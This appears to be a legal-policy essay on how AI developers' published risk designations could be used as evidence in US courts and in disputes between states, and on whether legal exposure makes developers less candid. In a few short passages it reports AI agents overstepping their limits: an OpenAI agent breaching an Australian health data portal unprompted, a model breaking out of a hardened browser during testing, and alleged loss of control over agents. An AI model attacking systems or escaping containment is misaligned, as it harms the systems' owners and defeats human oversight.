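### Precautions before any harm

The worry about deterrence seems to apply to A's decision in March as well. A developer considering filters can expect a plaintiff to cite them one day as proof that it knew of the danger. Some federal courts used to accept this argument. In *Kelly v. Crown Equipment Company* (1992), the Third Circuit repeated its earlier view that the rule could exclude changes a manufacturer made before the accident. The 1997 amendment ended that. Richardson, in *The Proposed Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 407*, criticised the drafters for covering only measures taken after the accident.

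The best reason for limiting the rule to measures taken after the harm is that the developer's incentives change at that point. A's March filters made an attack, and therefore a lawsuit, less likely, so A had a financial reason to add them even if a plaintiff might cite them later. The October checks came too late to prevent the September attack. Without the rule, they could only have hurt A in a lawsuit over that attack, and its lawyers might have advised it to wait.

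Earlier precautions are also better evidence than later repairs. Baron Bramwell objected to judging people by what they learned from the accident, but the March filters show what A knew and could do while it still had a choice. Almost every safeguard is a precaution against something that has not happened yet, so a rule that excluded them all would leave the jury with little evidence of whether A had been careful. It would also prevent A from using the filters in its own defense.

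The line is harder to defend when a company cannot reach the products it has already released. The manufacturer in *Diehl* had redesigned its machine in 1983 to enclose the rear wheels, and the court held that Rule 407 did not protect the change because it came 16 years before the accident. Machines built in 1970 were still on the roads, so the improvement had created evidence for anyone they injured. A developer that publishes its model's weights is in the same position, because it cannot recall copies already downloaded. If it removes dangerous biology from the training data for its second version, people later harmed by the first can cite the improvement. A developer that runs its model only on its own servers can give every user the safer version at once.

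## Designations in disputes over treaty compliance

A government that accuses another of breaking a treaty may want to cite a designation by one of the other country's companies. The International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states, would allow this because it has no hearsay rule and weighs whatever the two sides submit. Although a designation by Developer A is A's own statement in an American suit against A, the company has signed no treaty and does not speak for the country where it has its headquarters. The accusing government must therefore connect the designation to something the other state itself did, said or knew.

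### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

A state is responsible for private conduct only in limited circumstances. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set these out in its *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat the main ones as customary law, which binds states even if they have not signed a treaty.

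Under article 4, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, such as ministries, the army and regional governments. Article 5 adds private bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a security firm that guards a state's prisoners. Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, and article 11 covers conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts as its own.

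Suppose a government institute in state X, where A is based, tested A's model before release. The institute is an organ of X, so its test report is X's own document. The designation remains A's own, even if A relied on the institute's results. Article 5 doesn't make it X's, because a company that assesses its own product is not exercising public power, even where a law such as SB 53 requires the assessment. Article 5 might apply if X let A decide whether other companies could release their models.

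Supplying the model to X's army does little to make A's conduct attributable to X. The United States financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the contras' abuses would count as American conduct only if the US had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. A company with an ordinary sales contract is much further from state control than the contras were. But if the army instructed A to deliver a version without its biology filters, X would be responsible under article 8 for the filters' removal, and under article 4 for whatever its soldiers did with the model.

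Article 11 requires more than approval. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the court held that Iran had failed to protect the embassy but that the seizure was not at first Iran's act. The occupation became Iran's act when Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it and decided that it should continue. A minister who praises a designation as a sign of A's diligence has done much less than that. Even if X did adopt the designation, it would be taking responsibility only for publishing it, and the accusing government usually wants to prove something else, such as what A's model can do.

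### When a minister repeats a designation

Ministers speak for the state. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice gave "particular probative value" to statements in which high officials acknowledged facts unfavourable to their own state, and it was willing to treat them as a form of admission. The court had more need of such evidence because the US had withdrawn from the proceedings. It treated press articles more cautiously, using them to corroborate facts or to show that facts were public knowledge. Unlike the American rule on party statements, the court's approach to official statements depends on whether the statement was damaging to the state.

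If X's technology minister tells parliament that A has designated its model High, her statement proves that X's government knew of the designation by then, but she has not vouched for it. If she says that X's own institute tested the model and found that it can help a novice make a weapon, she has acknowledged a fact damaging to X, and a court would take it seriously whatever A wrote. X could still argue that she exaggerated the danger to get a bill passed. If she says that the model is safe, the statement serves X's interest and proves little.

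A minister can also make a promise that binds the state. In *Nuclear Tests* (1974), Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the case was pending, the French president and two ministers said publicly that France would stop atmospheric testing after its 1974 series. The court held that these statements bound France because it had made them publicly and intended to be bound. No other state had to accept the promise or give anything in return.

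The court has been cautious with such statements since. In *Frontier Dispute* (1986), Mali's president had told a journalist that his country would accept an African commission's ruling on its border even if the line ran through his capital. The judges did not treat the remark as binding, partly because Mali and its neighbour could have made an ordinary agreement instead. In a 2006 judgment in the Democratic Republic of the Congo's case against Rwanda, the court accepted that ministers can bind a state on matters within their own field, but it found a Rwandan justice minister's statement too indefinite. X's technology minister might bind X by promising an international summit that no company would release a High model there without named safeguards, but probably not by telling an interviewer that she expected companies to keep their word.

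Recent American statements about AI would be hard to read as binding. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no written text. Bessent was describing an agreement rather than making a promise, and military operations are outside a treasury secretary's field. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes Trump telling leaders in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", which makes it even harder to infer an intention to accept legal limits.

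### What a state should have known

The accusing government has a better argument, based on the duty of due diligence. International law often requires a state to make reasonable efforts to stop private actors under its control from harming others. A state breaches this duty by its own inaction, so the argument does not require treating A's conduct as X's. A designation can help to prove what the state knew when it failed to act.

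*Corfu Channel* (1949) arose after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and more than forty sailors died. Nobody could prove who had laid the mines. The International Court of Justice held that Albania's control of the waters did not by itself prove that it knew about the mines. But because Britain could not investigate on Albanian territory, the court allowed it to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and experts who visited the coast concluded that lookouts there would have noticed the minelaying. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships.

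A government accused of ignoring a dangerous AI model is in a weaker position than Albania was in the Corfu Channel case, because a designation is public. Large developers now publish risk assessments partly because California requires it, and California's officials are organs of the United States under Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility. The US would therefore struggle to defend itself by arguing that nobody in Washington had read the assessments. France or Germany would have a better excuse for not knowing what a confidential Model Report contained, because developers send those reports to the European Commission.

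In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia* (2007), which concerned the Srebrenica genocide, the International Court of Justice held that a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk that genocide will be committed.

What counts as reasonable effort also changes as knowledge improves. *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), covers countries that sponsor private companies to mine the deep seabed. It says that measures once diligent enough may stop being so in light of new scientific or technological knowledge, and that riskier activities call for greater care. It also says that a state cannot meet its duty merely by signing a contract with the company. By the same reasoning, a government that relied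 on its developers' voluntary promises would have difficulty showing reasonable effort once it knew from a designation that a model might be dangerous.

The seabed opinion is particularly useful for precautionary designations. The American Society of International Law noted that the judges required precaution even where the scientific evidence was insufficient, provided there were "plausible indications of potential risk". In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice agreed that a state that disregards such indications is not being diligent. A developer's "cannot rule out" designation fits this standard well if it is based on worrying test results.

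The climate opinion adds several points that would matter for AI. A state must seek the scientific information it needs to assess a risk rather than wait for companies to volunteer it. It must regulate private operators and then monitor and enforce the rules, and richer states must do more. Some governments had argued that they were not responsible for what private companies emitted. The court replied that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate, so there is no need to attribute the companies' conduct to it. Völkerrechtsblog's *The private life of the ICJ advisory opinion on climate change* concludes that private conduct is relevant both to a state's obligations and to how far it has met them.

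*Pulp Mills* (2010) shows that such a claim is still hard to win. Argentina objected to a Finnish company's pulp mill, which Uruguay had authorised on the river between the two countries. The court held that Uruguay had to assess the mill's environmental impact and supervise the company, and found that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina of its plans in time. But Argentina did not prove that Uruguay had been careless about the pollution.

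Most cases about a state's duty to prevent harm from its territory concern the environment, and governments disagree about whether the duty also applies to cyber operations. In 2015, a UN group of experts recommended, as a voluntary norm, that states not knowingly allow others to use their territory for unlawful cyber operations. Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to make this a binding rule.

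The disagreement may already apply to one incident. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. OpenAI had already designated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, so Australia could argue that the US had public warning of what such models could do. But the designation did not cover unprompted attacks, so what OpenAI told American officials before the breach about its agents' behaviour would matter more.

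### A treaty on help with biological weapons

No treaty yet limits the capabilities of AI models, so this section uses a hypothetical one. Suppose that Developer A is in X, Developer B is in Y, and both countries have ratified a treaty that forbids them to allow the deployment of any model that gives novices serious help in making biological weapons, unless the model has the two safeguards that A's framework promised, biology filters and identity checks. As before, A makes its designation on 1 March with only the filters running, and B releases its model on 1 June with neither safeguard.

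X would accuse Y of ignoring a clear warning. From 1 March, Y's officials were able to read that a leading developer could not rule out this danger in its own model. They had three months to test B's model or order B to wait, and they did neither. Y would reply, as B would in a tort suit, that the doubt concerned another company's product. Y would add that A's threshold refers to meaningful help while the treaty refers to serious help, and that it never agreed to let a foreign company define its obligations. These are good answers to the claim that B's model was dangerous, but much less convincing reasons for not testing it.

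The result therefore depends on what kind of duty the treaty creates. If each state must run a system for testing models and enforcing the safeguards, Y broke the treaty by having none, and A's designation helps to show that the failure was serious. If the treaty requires states only to prevent the deployment of dangerous models, X must prove more. In the Srebrenica case, the court held that a state is responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. By analogy, X would have to prove that B's model actually gave novices serious help.

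X can look for that proof without Y's cooperation. B sells access to its model, so X's institute could open an account and run the tests that A ran. Y might object that this broke B's terms of use, but the objection would probably not keep the results out of evidence. In *Corfu Channel*, the court held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the minefield without permission, but it still relied on the mines recovered in the sweep. Y's stronger objections are that the institute is not neutral and that B may have changed the model since June.

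Neither state could obtain the companies' internal records as easily as a plaintiff can in an American lawsuit. The court can ask a government for documents and note a refusal, but it has no power over a company. When Britain withheld naval orders in *Corfu Channel* on grounds of secrecy, the judges drew no conclusion against it. A public designation may therefore carry more weight between states than it would in an American court, because there may be little other evidence.

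Y can also use the designation against X, and with more force. A is X's own company, and X learned from its announcement in March that the model might fall under the treaty. X then left the model on the market for six months without the identity checks. X could answer that A never found that its model gave serious help, so the treaty did not apply. But that answer would damage X's own case. If X did not have to act on a doubt about A's model, it would be hard to argue that Y had to act on a doubt about B's.

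X would do better to defend its own efforts. If it had made identity checks a legal requirement, inspected A in June and set a deadline, a court applying a duty of effort might find it diligent even though A missed the deadline. Y would have nothing comparable to show. If X had only trusted A to follow its framework, the two governments would have been about equally passive, and only X would have a document proving it had been warned.

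Either state might also claim that it alone decides what counts as serious help, perhaps by accepting whatever threshold its companies have chosen. Governments made a similar argument about the Paris Agreement, which lets each country set its own targets for cutting emissions. The International Court of Justice held that this discretion is limited and that the targets must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the agreement's temperature goal, relying on wording that requires each country's "highest possible ambition". A state that accepted a threshold no model could ever reach would probably lose on similar reasoning if the AI treaty had a clear purpose, but vaguer drafting would leave it more room.

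If the September attack injured people in a third country, that country could accuse Y of a breach without proving that the breach caused the attack. The court would award compensation only if the causal link were "sufficiently direct and certain", and Y would argue that the attackers could have used A's model or a textbook instead.

### Agreements in force and under discussion

The closest treaty is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, to which the US and China both belong. Article IV requires each party to take any necessary measures to prevent the development and production of biological weapons on its territory. If someone in Y used B's model to make one, other parties could cite A's designation to argue that Y had neglected an obvious measure. But the convention was not written with AI in mind, and it has no inspectors or court. A party can complain to the UN Security Council,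 where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

The Council of Europe's (2024) framework convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the only treaty devoted to AI in general. It requires parties to address the risks of private companies' AI systems and, where appropriate, to have systems tested before first use. It excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use, so it would seldom apply to a designation of an unreleased model. It does not mention developers' thresholds or designations, but it requires parties to document risks and exchange relevant information about them, including risks found in research and in the private sector.

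The convention is also not in force, because it needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the US, Britain and Japan, but only the European Union, which is not a member of the Council, had ratified it. Each party chooses how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to them, while the EU will rely on its AI Act. If two parties disagreed about a designation, the conference of the parties could help them reach a "friendly settlement" but could not impose one.

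The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if both states have consented. States give this consent in some treaties, and more than seventy have accepted the court's jurisdiction in general terms, often with exceptions. The US withdrew its general acceptance during the Nicaragua case, and China has no general acceptance in force. The UN General Assembly can still ask the court for an advisory opinion without any state's consent, as it did on climate change. Such an opinion could explain what due diligence requires of countries that host AI developers, but it would not normally decide whether a particular country had broken the law.

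The dialogue between the United States and China has no power to settle disputes either. In September 2026 they agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for incidents, which Mint's *US-China AI hotline* describes as part of an eight-point consensus. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information the two sides would share. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent said in November he also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He has suggested that future talks could cover the spread of biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global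 governance* gives China's response).

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. A Critical designation could be one trigger for notification, although nobody is known to have proposed this.

If the US warned China through the channel that a Chinese company's model was dangerous, China could not later claim that it had not known. The warning would be stronger evidence of knowledge than a designation that a foreign ministry might never have read. International courts usually disregard concessions made in settlement negotiations, but a warning about a model is not a concession. Even without a court, the warning would be useful, since governments also use such evidence to justify sanctions and persuade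 allies.

No government is known to have published a draft treaty that gives a developer's designation any legal effect. Private groups have written draft treaties. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, proposed one in November 2025 that limits training mainly by the computing power used. Inspectors could check computing power at a data centre without relying on a developer's opinion of its own model.

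## Whether legal exposure makes developers less candid

Courts and governments can use a designation only if a developer has published one. Developer A tested its model and announced its doubts, which gave its opponents a dated statement to read to a jury, whereas Developer B published nothing, so its victims have to reconstruct what it should have known. Other developers may respond by finding out less, or by disclosing less of what they find. Ramakrishnan thinks the fear of tort suits will push AI companies in this direction, which especially worries him because governments and the public depend on the companies to discover what their models can do.

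### The argument from toxic chemicals

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that American courts give chemical manufacturers a reason not to study their own products. Someone who blames a chemical for her cancer must produce research showing that the chemical can cause it. The manufacturer is in the best position to do that research, but if it finds a hazard, it gives the plaintiff the evidence she needs. If it does no research, probably nobody else will, and the claim fails.

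Some courts offer a defence to companies whose testing was as good as the science of the time allowed. Wagner thought the defence too unreliable to change companies' incentives, because not every state recognises it and plaintiffs often choose where to sue. A jury might also decide that the testing fell slightly short, and the plaintiff could then use the results against the company. Margaret Berger, another law professor, reached a similar conclusion in the same year. She proposed that courts stop requiring proof that a chemical can cause the plaintiff's disease, and instead hold companies liable for failing to investigate and disclose its risks.

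There was little testing. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) reported that basic safety data were missing for most of the important chemicals in American commerce, and *Beyond Tort* reports that nearly 75% of the chemicals sold in the largest volumes had no basic toxicity results in the public record. This doesn't prove that liability was the reason, since tests cost money and regulators rarely demanded them. Wagner acknowledged that nobody seemed to have measured how liability rules affect testing for long-term harm. From 1998, under pressure from environmentalists and the federal government, companies volunteered to provide basic data on more than 2,000 high-volume chemicals. They were still exposed to the same lawsuits, so liability cannot have been the only obstacle.

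Ramakrishnan applies the argument to AI. Testing a model produces evidence of what it can do, which helps a plaintiff prove causation. The test records also show that the company knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive as well as compensatory damages. A self-interested company that expects these consequences will test less, avoid looking closely at worrying results, and publish less. He accepts that AI companies are not driven only by self-interest, but sees no reason to assume they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

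He also acknowledges that much of the incentive has nothing to do with lawsuits, since bad results can frighten customers and attract unwelcome attention, but he thinks liability strengthens it. He considers the incentive worse in AI than in industries such as cars and chemicals, where regulators can demand tests and disclosures. California's SB 53 weakens that comparison by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but the developers still choose most of the tests.

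### How much ignorance would protect an AI developer

Wagner limited her argument to harms that appear long after exposure and have many possible causes. If a product injures someone immediately, the victim can usually prove the cause without the manufacturer's research. Harm from AI falls somewhere between the two. A cyberattack does its damage at once, but the victim may not know that the attackers used a model.

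The victim has to show that the model was capable of helping and that the attackers used it. Outsiders can often investigate capability themselves. An expert can open an account and test the model in a few weeks, while a study of whether a chemical causes cancer can take years. A developer that skips its own biology tests therefore gains much less protection than a chemical company did by skipping cancer studies. It gains more if it has since withdrawn the model or never released it. The research model that OpenAI mainly blamed for the Hugging Face attack was for internal use only, so a plaintiff would need a court order to test it.

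Evidence that attackers used a model is much harder to find outside the developer than evidence of what the model can do, because only the developer has the usage logs. Legal exposure therefore gives a developer more reason to keep few records of what its customers do than to avoid testing its models.

Missing evidence does not always protect a developer. Ramakrishnan notes that judges often demand less proof of causation from a plaintiff who has strong proof of carelessness. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. The California Supreme Court required the owners to prove that a lifeguard would have made no difference, partly because the lifeguard they should have employed would also have been a witness. Victims of an AI-assisted attack could make the same argument against a developer that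 failed to keep the logs any careful developer would have kept.

### What a developer risks by not testing

Test results increase damages mainly when a company ignores them, as Ford did with the Pinto. A company that finds a danger and fixes it is less likely to hurt anyone and, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, less likely to lose in court if someone is hurt anyway. So the incentive to remain ignorant depends on the cost of the remedy. A developer that expects a bad result to oblige it to buy $20 million of filters has little reason to fear the test, but its executives may prefer not to know if the only remedy is to hold back a model that would earn billions.

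Plaintiffs are already suing over inadequate testing. In several complaints against OpenAI over suicides and a killing, they allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety tests on GPT-4o into one week. Some also claim that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by claiming that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Every defendant claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, and a developer that plans to make that defence needs tests to support it.

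Ramakrishnan gives another reason companies might test when a harm could be large enough to bankrupt them. Under negligence law, a company's chief lawyer can tell executives that careful testing might save the company, because a jury that finds it was careful will award nothing. That advice would be wrong under strict liability, where the company pays however careful it was.

Directors face some personal risk too. According to *A Primer on Corporate Investigations*, a guide by the law firm Cravath, directors of Delaware corporations can be liable for failing to investigate when they knew or should have known of possible illegal activity. Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are both Delaware corporations. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed an investor to sue the directors of an ice cream company after contaminated products killed three people, because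 he had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Such claims belong to investors and are hard to win. But SB 53 now makes frameworks binding, so a board that never asked whether the company was following its framework would be taking an unnecessary risk.

Finally, employees may disclose what a developer leaves out. SB 53 protects staff who report catastrophic risks, and much of what plaintiffs allege about GPT-4o's testing came from people who had worked at OpenAI. If a developer drops a test because of what it might show, the evaluators who wanted to run it may disclose that decision.

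### Strict liability and published weights

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would not solve the problem. Plaintiffs would no longer need to prove what the company knew, but that knowledge would still affect punitive damages, and probably how generous juries are about pain and suffering. Evidence of causation would also do the developer more damage, because victims would win once they had proved causation. He gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish its model's weights. Attackers who run a downloaded copy leave no logs with the developer, so publishing the weights is riskier but also makes lawsuits harder for victims to win.

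Suppose an attack using developer A's model would cause $1 billion of damage. If A keeps the model on its own servers, the chance of an attack is 1%, and A's logs let victims prove the model's role in 80% of cases. If A publishes the weights, the chance of an attack is 2%, but victims can prove the model's role in only 20% of cases. Under strict liability, A expects to pay $8 million if it keeps the model on its servers and $4 million if it publishes the weights. Now suppose victims must also prove negligence, and juries would find A careless in a quarter of the cases involving its servers and three-quarters of those involving published weights. A's expected payments become $2 million and $3 million, so keeping the model on its servers is now cheaper as well as safer.

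The result depends on juries treating publication as careless. If they found A negligent half the time however it released the model, publishing the weights would again cost half as much. Publication also benefits researchers and small companies, and a jury might reasonably give A credit for that.

The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1992 that strict liability gives a company good reason to find out how to prevent harm, because the company has to pay for all the harm it causes. His reasoning assumes that victims can prove who harmed them, which Ramakrishnan doubts. Where a developer's logs are complete, Shavell's argument is stronger than Ramakrishnan's. Ramakrishnan concludes that each system discourages investigation more than the other in one respect, and that no liability rule removes the problem entirely.

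### Ways of being less candid

The chilling effect of legal exposure on developers' candour could take several forms, some much easier to notice than others.

The crudest way for a developer to avoid creating damaging evidence is to run fewer tests. This is probably the least likely response from a large company, which also needs to know what its models can do in order to improve and sell them. A missing test is also fairly conspicuous when competitors publish theirs. A developer could more easily run the test badly, for example by stopping before its testers have learned how to get the model to perform at its best.

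Staff could also stop writing things down. An evaluator's blunt message to a colleague can be evidence against her employer in federal court, so a company might tell its staff to discuss alarming results only by phone or with a lawyer present. Courts can penalise a company for destroying records once it expects a lawsuit, but no general rule requires it to create records. The public would see no difference in the system card, and the company would lose the record it needs to learn from its mistakes.

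Vague wording is an even easier way to limit liability. Wagner distinguished questions that scientists cannot answer from questions that a company could have answered but did not. AI developers face both kinds. Nobody can ethically ask novices to build a biological weapon, so some doubt about whether a model meets that threshold will always remain. But a company may also be in doubt because it stopped testing early, and one that wants to keep its liability low has no reason to tell readers which kind of doubt it means.

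A developer might instead raise the threshold. If A changed its definition of High from "meaningful" help for a novice to "decisive" help, the same test results might no longer justify a designation, and A would not have to mention doubt. Anyone who compared the two versions would see the change, although A could honestly claim that experience had shown the old threshold was too low.

A developer could promise less in its framework, because under SB 53 a specific promise carries a legal risk that a vague one does not. Wagner (2004) criticized a similar pattern in environmental law, where companies that investigate the harm they cause can expect more regulation for doing so. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex likewise depended on OpenAI's own designation and promises.

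Tort suits therefore encourage developers to be cautious about their records and findings, while SB 53 encourages caution about the promises they make. Neither gives them much reason to stop testing altogether.

### Designating too readily

Legal exposure could also have the opposite effect. "Cannot rule out" is a safer statement to publish than a finding that the model falls below the threshold, which later tests may contradict. If the developer also adds safeguards, it can argue that it was more careful than its tests required. A cautious lawyer might recommend a precautionary designation whenever there is any doubt.

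Something similar happened in California under Proposition 65, a 1986 law that requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to listed chemicals and lets private citizens sue those that do not. Because a sign costs much less than a lawsuit, warnings spread to hotels and car parks, and people who see them everywhere learn very little from any one of them. In 2018, a judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn their customers about a chemical produced by roasting, and the state exempted coffee the following year.

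Designating a model costs more than posting a warning sign because it triggers safeguards, which should discourage needless designations, at least at first. But once a developer has built good biology filters for one model, adding them to the next costs much less, and designating every new model may become the cheapest way to limit legal risk. Readers could then not tell from the designations which models were most dangerous.

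It is hard to tell whether legal exposure is already making developers less candid. Anthropic does not appear to have removed the ASL-3 protections from Claude Opus 4, although it had reserved the right to. This may be because the designation was right, or because nobody inside the company had much to gain from proving it unnecessary.

### Apologies, audits and research at Meta

Doctors face a similar choice about whether to admit a mistake. Thirty-nine American states and the District of Columbia have passed laws that keep a doctor's apology out of evidence, hoping that patients who receive one will be less likely to sue. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) tested this with records from a large malpractice insurer that covered about 90% of the doctors in one specialty from 2004 to 2011. According to Newswise's summary, about 4% of the roughly 9,000 doctors faced a claim during the period.

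The apology laws made no substantial difference to surgeons. For doctors who did not perform surgery, the total number of claims was unchanged, but a claim in a state with an apology law was 46% more likely to become a lawsuit, and average payments more than doubled. The researchers suggest that patients usually recognise a surgical mistake, such as a sponge left inside the body, on their own. A patient whose doctor overlooked a symptom may blame bad luck until the doctor apologises, and she then knows she has a case even though the law prevents her from quoting the apology in court.

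The study measures lawsuits, not candour, so it cannot show whether doctors became more honest. According to Vanderbilt University's (2017) account of an earlier version, the researchers could not count apologies and assumed that the laws produced more of them. Most of the laws also protect only expressions of sympathy, not explanations of what went wrong. Hospitals that train doctors when and how to apologise have reported fewer lawsuits, but they may differ from other hospitals in many ways.

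The study's explanation for the extra lawsuits is its most useful part for AI. Most victims of an AI-assisted crime are like the patient with the overlooked symptom, because they don't know that a model was involved. A report on a particular incident might tell a victim that she was harmed, whereas a designation would not. Fear of lawsuits would therefore probably suppress incident reports more than designations. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more often than it disclosed publicly. The allegation is untested, and if true it would fit this explanation, although OpenAI may have considered most of the incidents too minor to publish.

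Medicine also provides evidence against Ramakrishnan's argument. A 1996 study by the economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found that spending on elderly Americans treated in hospital for serious heart disease fell by 5% to 9% after states passed reforms that directly reduced doctors' liability, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Doctors who feared lawsuits had apparently been doing more than their patients needed. But a doctor's test reveals a disease she did not cause, and she can expect the patient's lawyer to notice if she leaves it out. An AI developer's tests reveal dangers in its own product, and outsiders may not know which tests it left out. Liability is more likely to increase testing when omissions are easy to see, so rules that require developers to publish what they tested should help.

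Companies that audit their own pollution face a problem more like the AI developer's. In the early 1990s, Colorado fined the brewer Coors for emissions that the company had discovered through its own study and reported. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) describes how such cases led several states to bar regulators and plaintiffs from obtaining companies' environmental audits or using them in court. If fear of legal consequences had been discouraging audits and disclosures, both should have increased in those states.

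Stoner and Miller (1999), in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws Have No Impact*, reported that a survey of companies found no effect of the laws on auditing or disclosure. Both writers worked for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had long opposed the laws, and surveys rely on companies to describe their own motives. But records of the violations that companies reported to the EPA also give no sign that confidentiality encouraged reports, though they give some sign that immunity from penalties did. Companies were more likely to report themselves if inspectors had recently visited or the EPA had singled out their industry for scrutiny. Some evidence does connect confidentiality laws to lower pollution, which suggests that a few companies audited more without telling anyone.

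Companies have also benefited from candour. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators moved enforcement away from companies that reported their own violations, and that companies that reported themselves and committed to self-policing then complied better with the law. An AI developer has less to gain from candour. No inspector regularly visits its research environments, so it does not expect a regulator to find the problem anyway, and it has no established record of leniency to rely on. OpenAI published a long technical report on the Hugging Face attack in August, and California sued the company in November.

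In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed evidence of harm to children who used its virtual reality products. Documents that current and former employees gave to Congress described lawyers screening, editing and sometimes blocking studies. The lawyers allegedly also suggested that researchers handle sensitive work so that it would qualify for attorney-client privilege. Meta replied that its critics had used a few examples to create a false narrative, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since the start of 2022.

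If the allegations are true, they show that the less visible kinds of chilling happen in practice, because Meta kept doing research but its lawyers changed what researchers could study and how they wrote about it. The allegations cannot show how common this is, or that lawsuits were the main cause. Meta reportedly tightened its rules after a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research in 2021, and fear of embarrassment could explain that as well as fear of liability. The strategy can also fail, as it did in October 2025, when a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that Meta could not use privilege to withhold certain messages in which lawyers had advised researchers to limit their findings on harm to teenagers.

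### What AI developers have done

No AI developer appears to have said publicly that legal risk changed a designation. A company would have little reason to admit it, so the evidence has to come from what developers published and when.

Fear of lawsuits does not easily explain the cautious wording. Anthropic used it for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI used it for ChatGPT agent that July, before California enacted SB 53 and before the Raine family sued OpenAI. The companies' own frameworks are a simpler explanation. Anthropic's, for example, required stronger safeguards even when the company was unsure whether a model needed them.

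OpenAI's wording then became firmer as its legal position worsened. By the end of August 2026, Florida had sued it and other states were making demands over the Hugging Face attack. On 1 September, it replaced "cannot rule out" with a statement that it believed GPT-6 Astra had met the Critical threshold. It designated a second model as Critical in October, while California was investigating. A company mainly concerned with what plaintiffs might quote would have kept the earlier wording.

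OpenAI had other reasons to be direct. Its testers had watched Astra break out of a hardened browser, so expressing mere doubt might have been misleading, and SB 53's ban on misleading statements may have encouraged candour in this case. OpenAI also told customers in the announcement that Astra was extremely capable. Both companies kept making designations throughout 2026, but their models also became more powerful, so more designations do not prove that the companies applied their thresholds as readily as before.

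Anthropic's change from "judge" to "treat" in September is harder to interpret. A lawyer might have asked for the weaker verb, but the evaluators may have been less certain about the second model.

Developers have weakened some of their promises, but competition seems to have influenced them at least as much as the law. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, five months before California enacted SB 53. The revised framework dropped persuasion as a tracked category and allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

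Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. It dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and moved some of its plans into a roadmap of goals that it did not present as binding. Anthropic cited competition, arguing that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That is a serious argument, but Anthropic could have made it in any year. Less than two months before the rewrite, SB 53 had made compliance with the framework compulsory, which greatly increased the legal risk of an unconditional promise to pause. The legal and commercial motives both favoured the same change, so the timing is not enough to tell how much each contributed.

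OpenAI says it wrote its second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain its work to regulators, and that may be its only purpose. But if OpenAI treats this document as the only one it is legally bound to follow, it can leave the more detailed promises of its Preparedness Framework in place with less risk of a penalty for breaking them.

The developers that have designated models may also be the wrong ones to study. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publish thresholds and designations before they had much legal reason to, and they would find it embarrassing to stop. A company that has never designated a model can avoid the legal risk by continuing not to, and nobody will see a change. If outside evaluators kept finding dangerous capabilities that such companies had not declared, that would be better evidence that legal exposure reduces candor than the wording of OpenAI's system cards,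 although commercial motives could also explain why the companies had not declared them.

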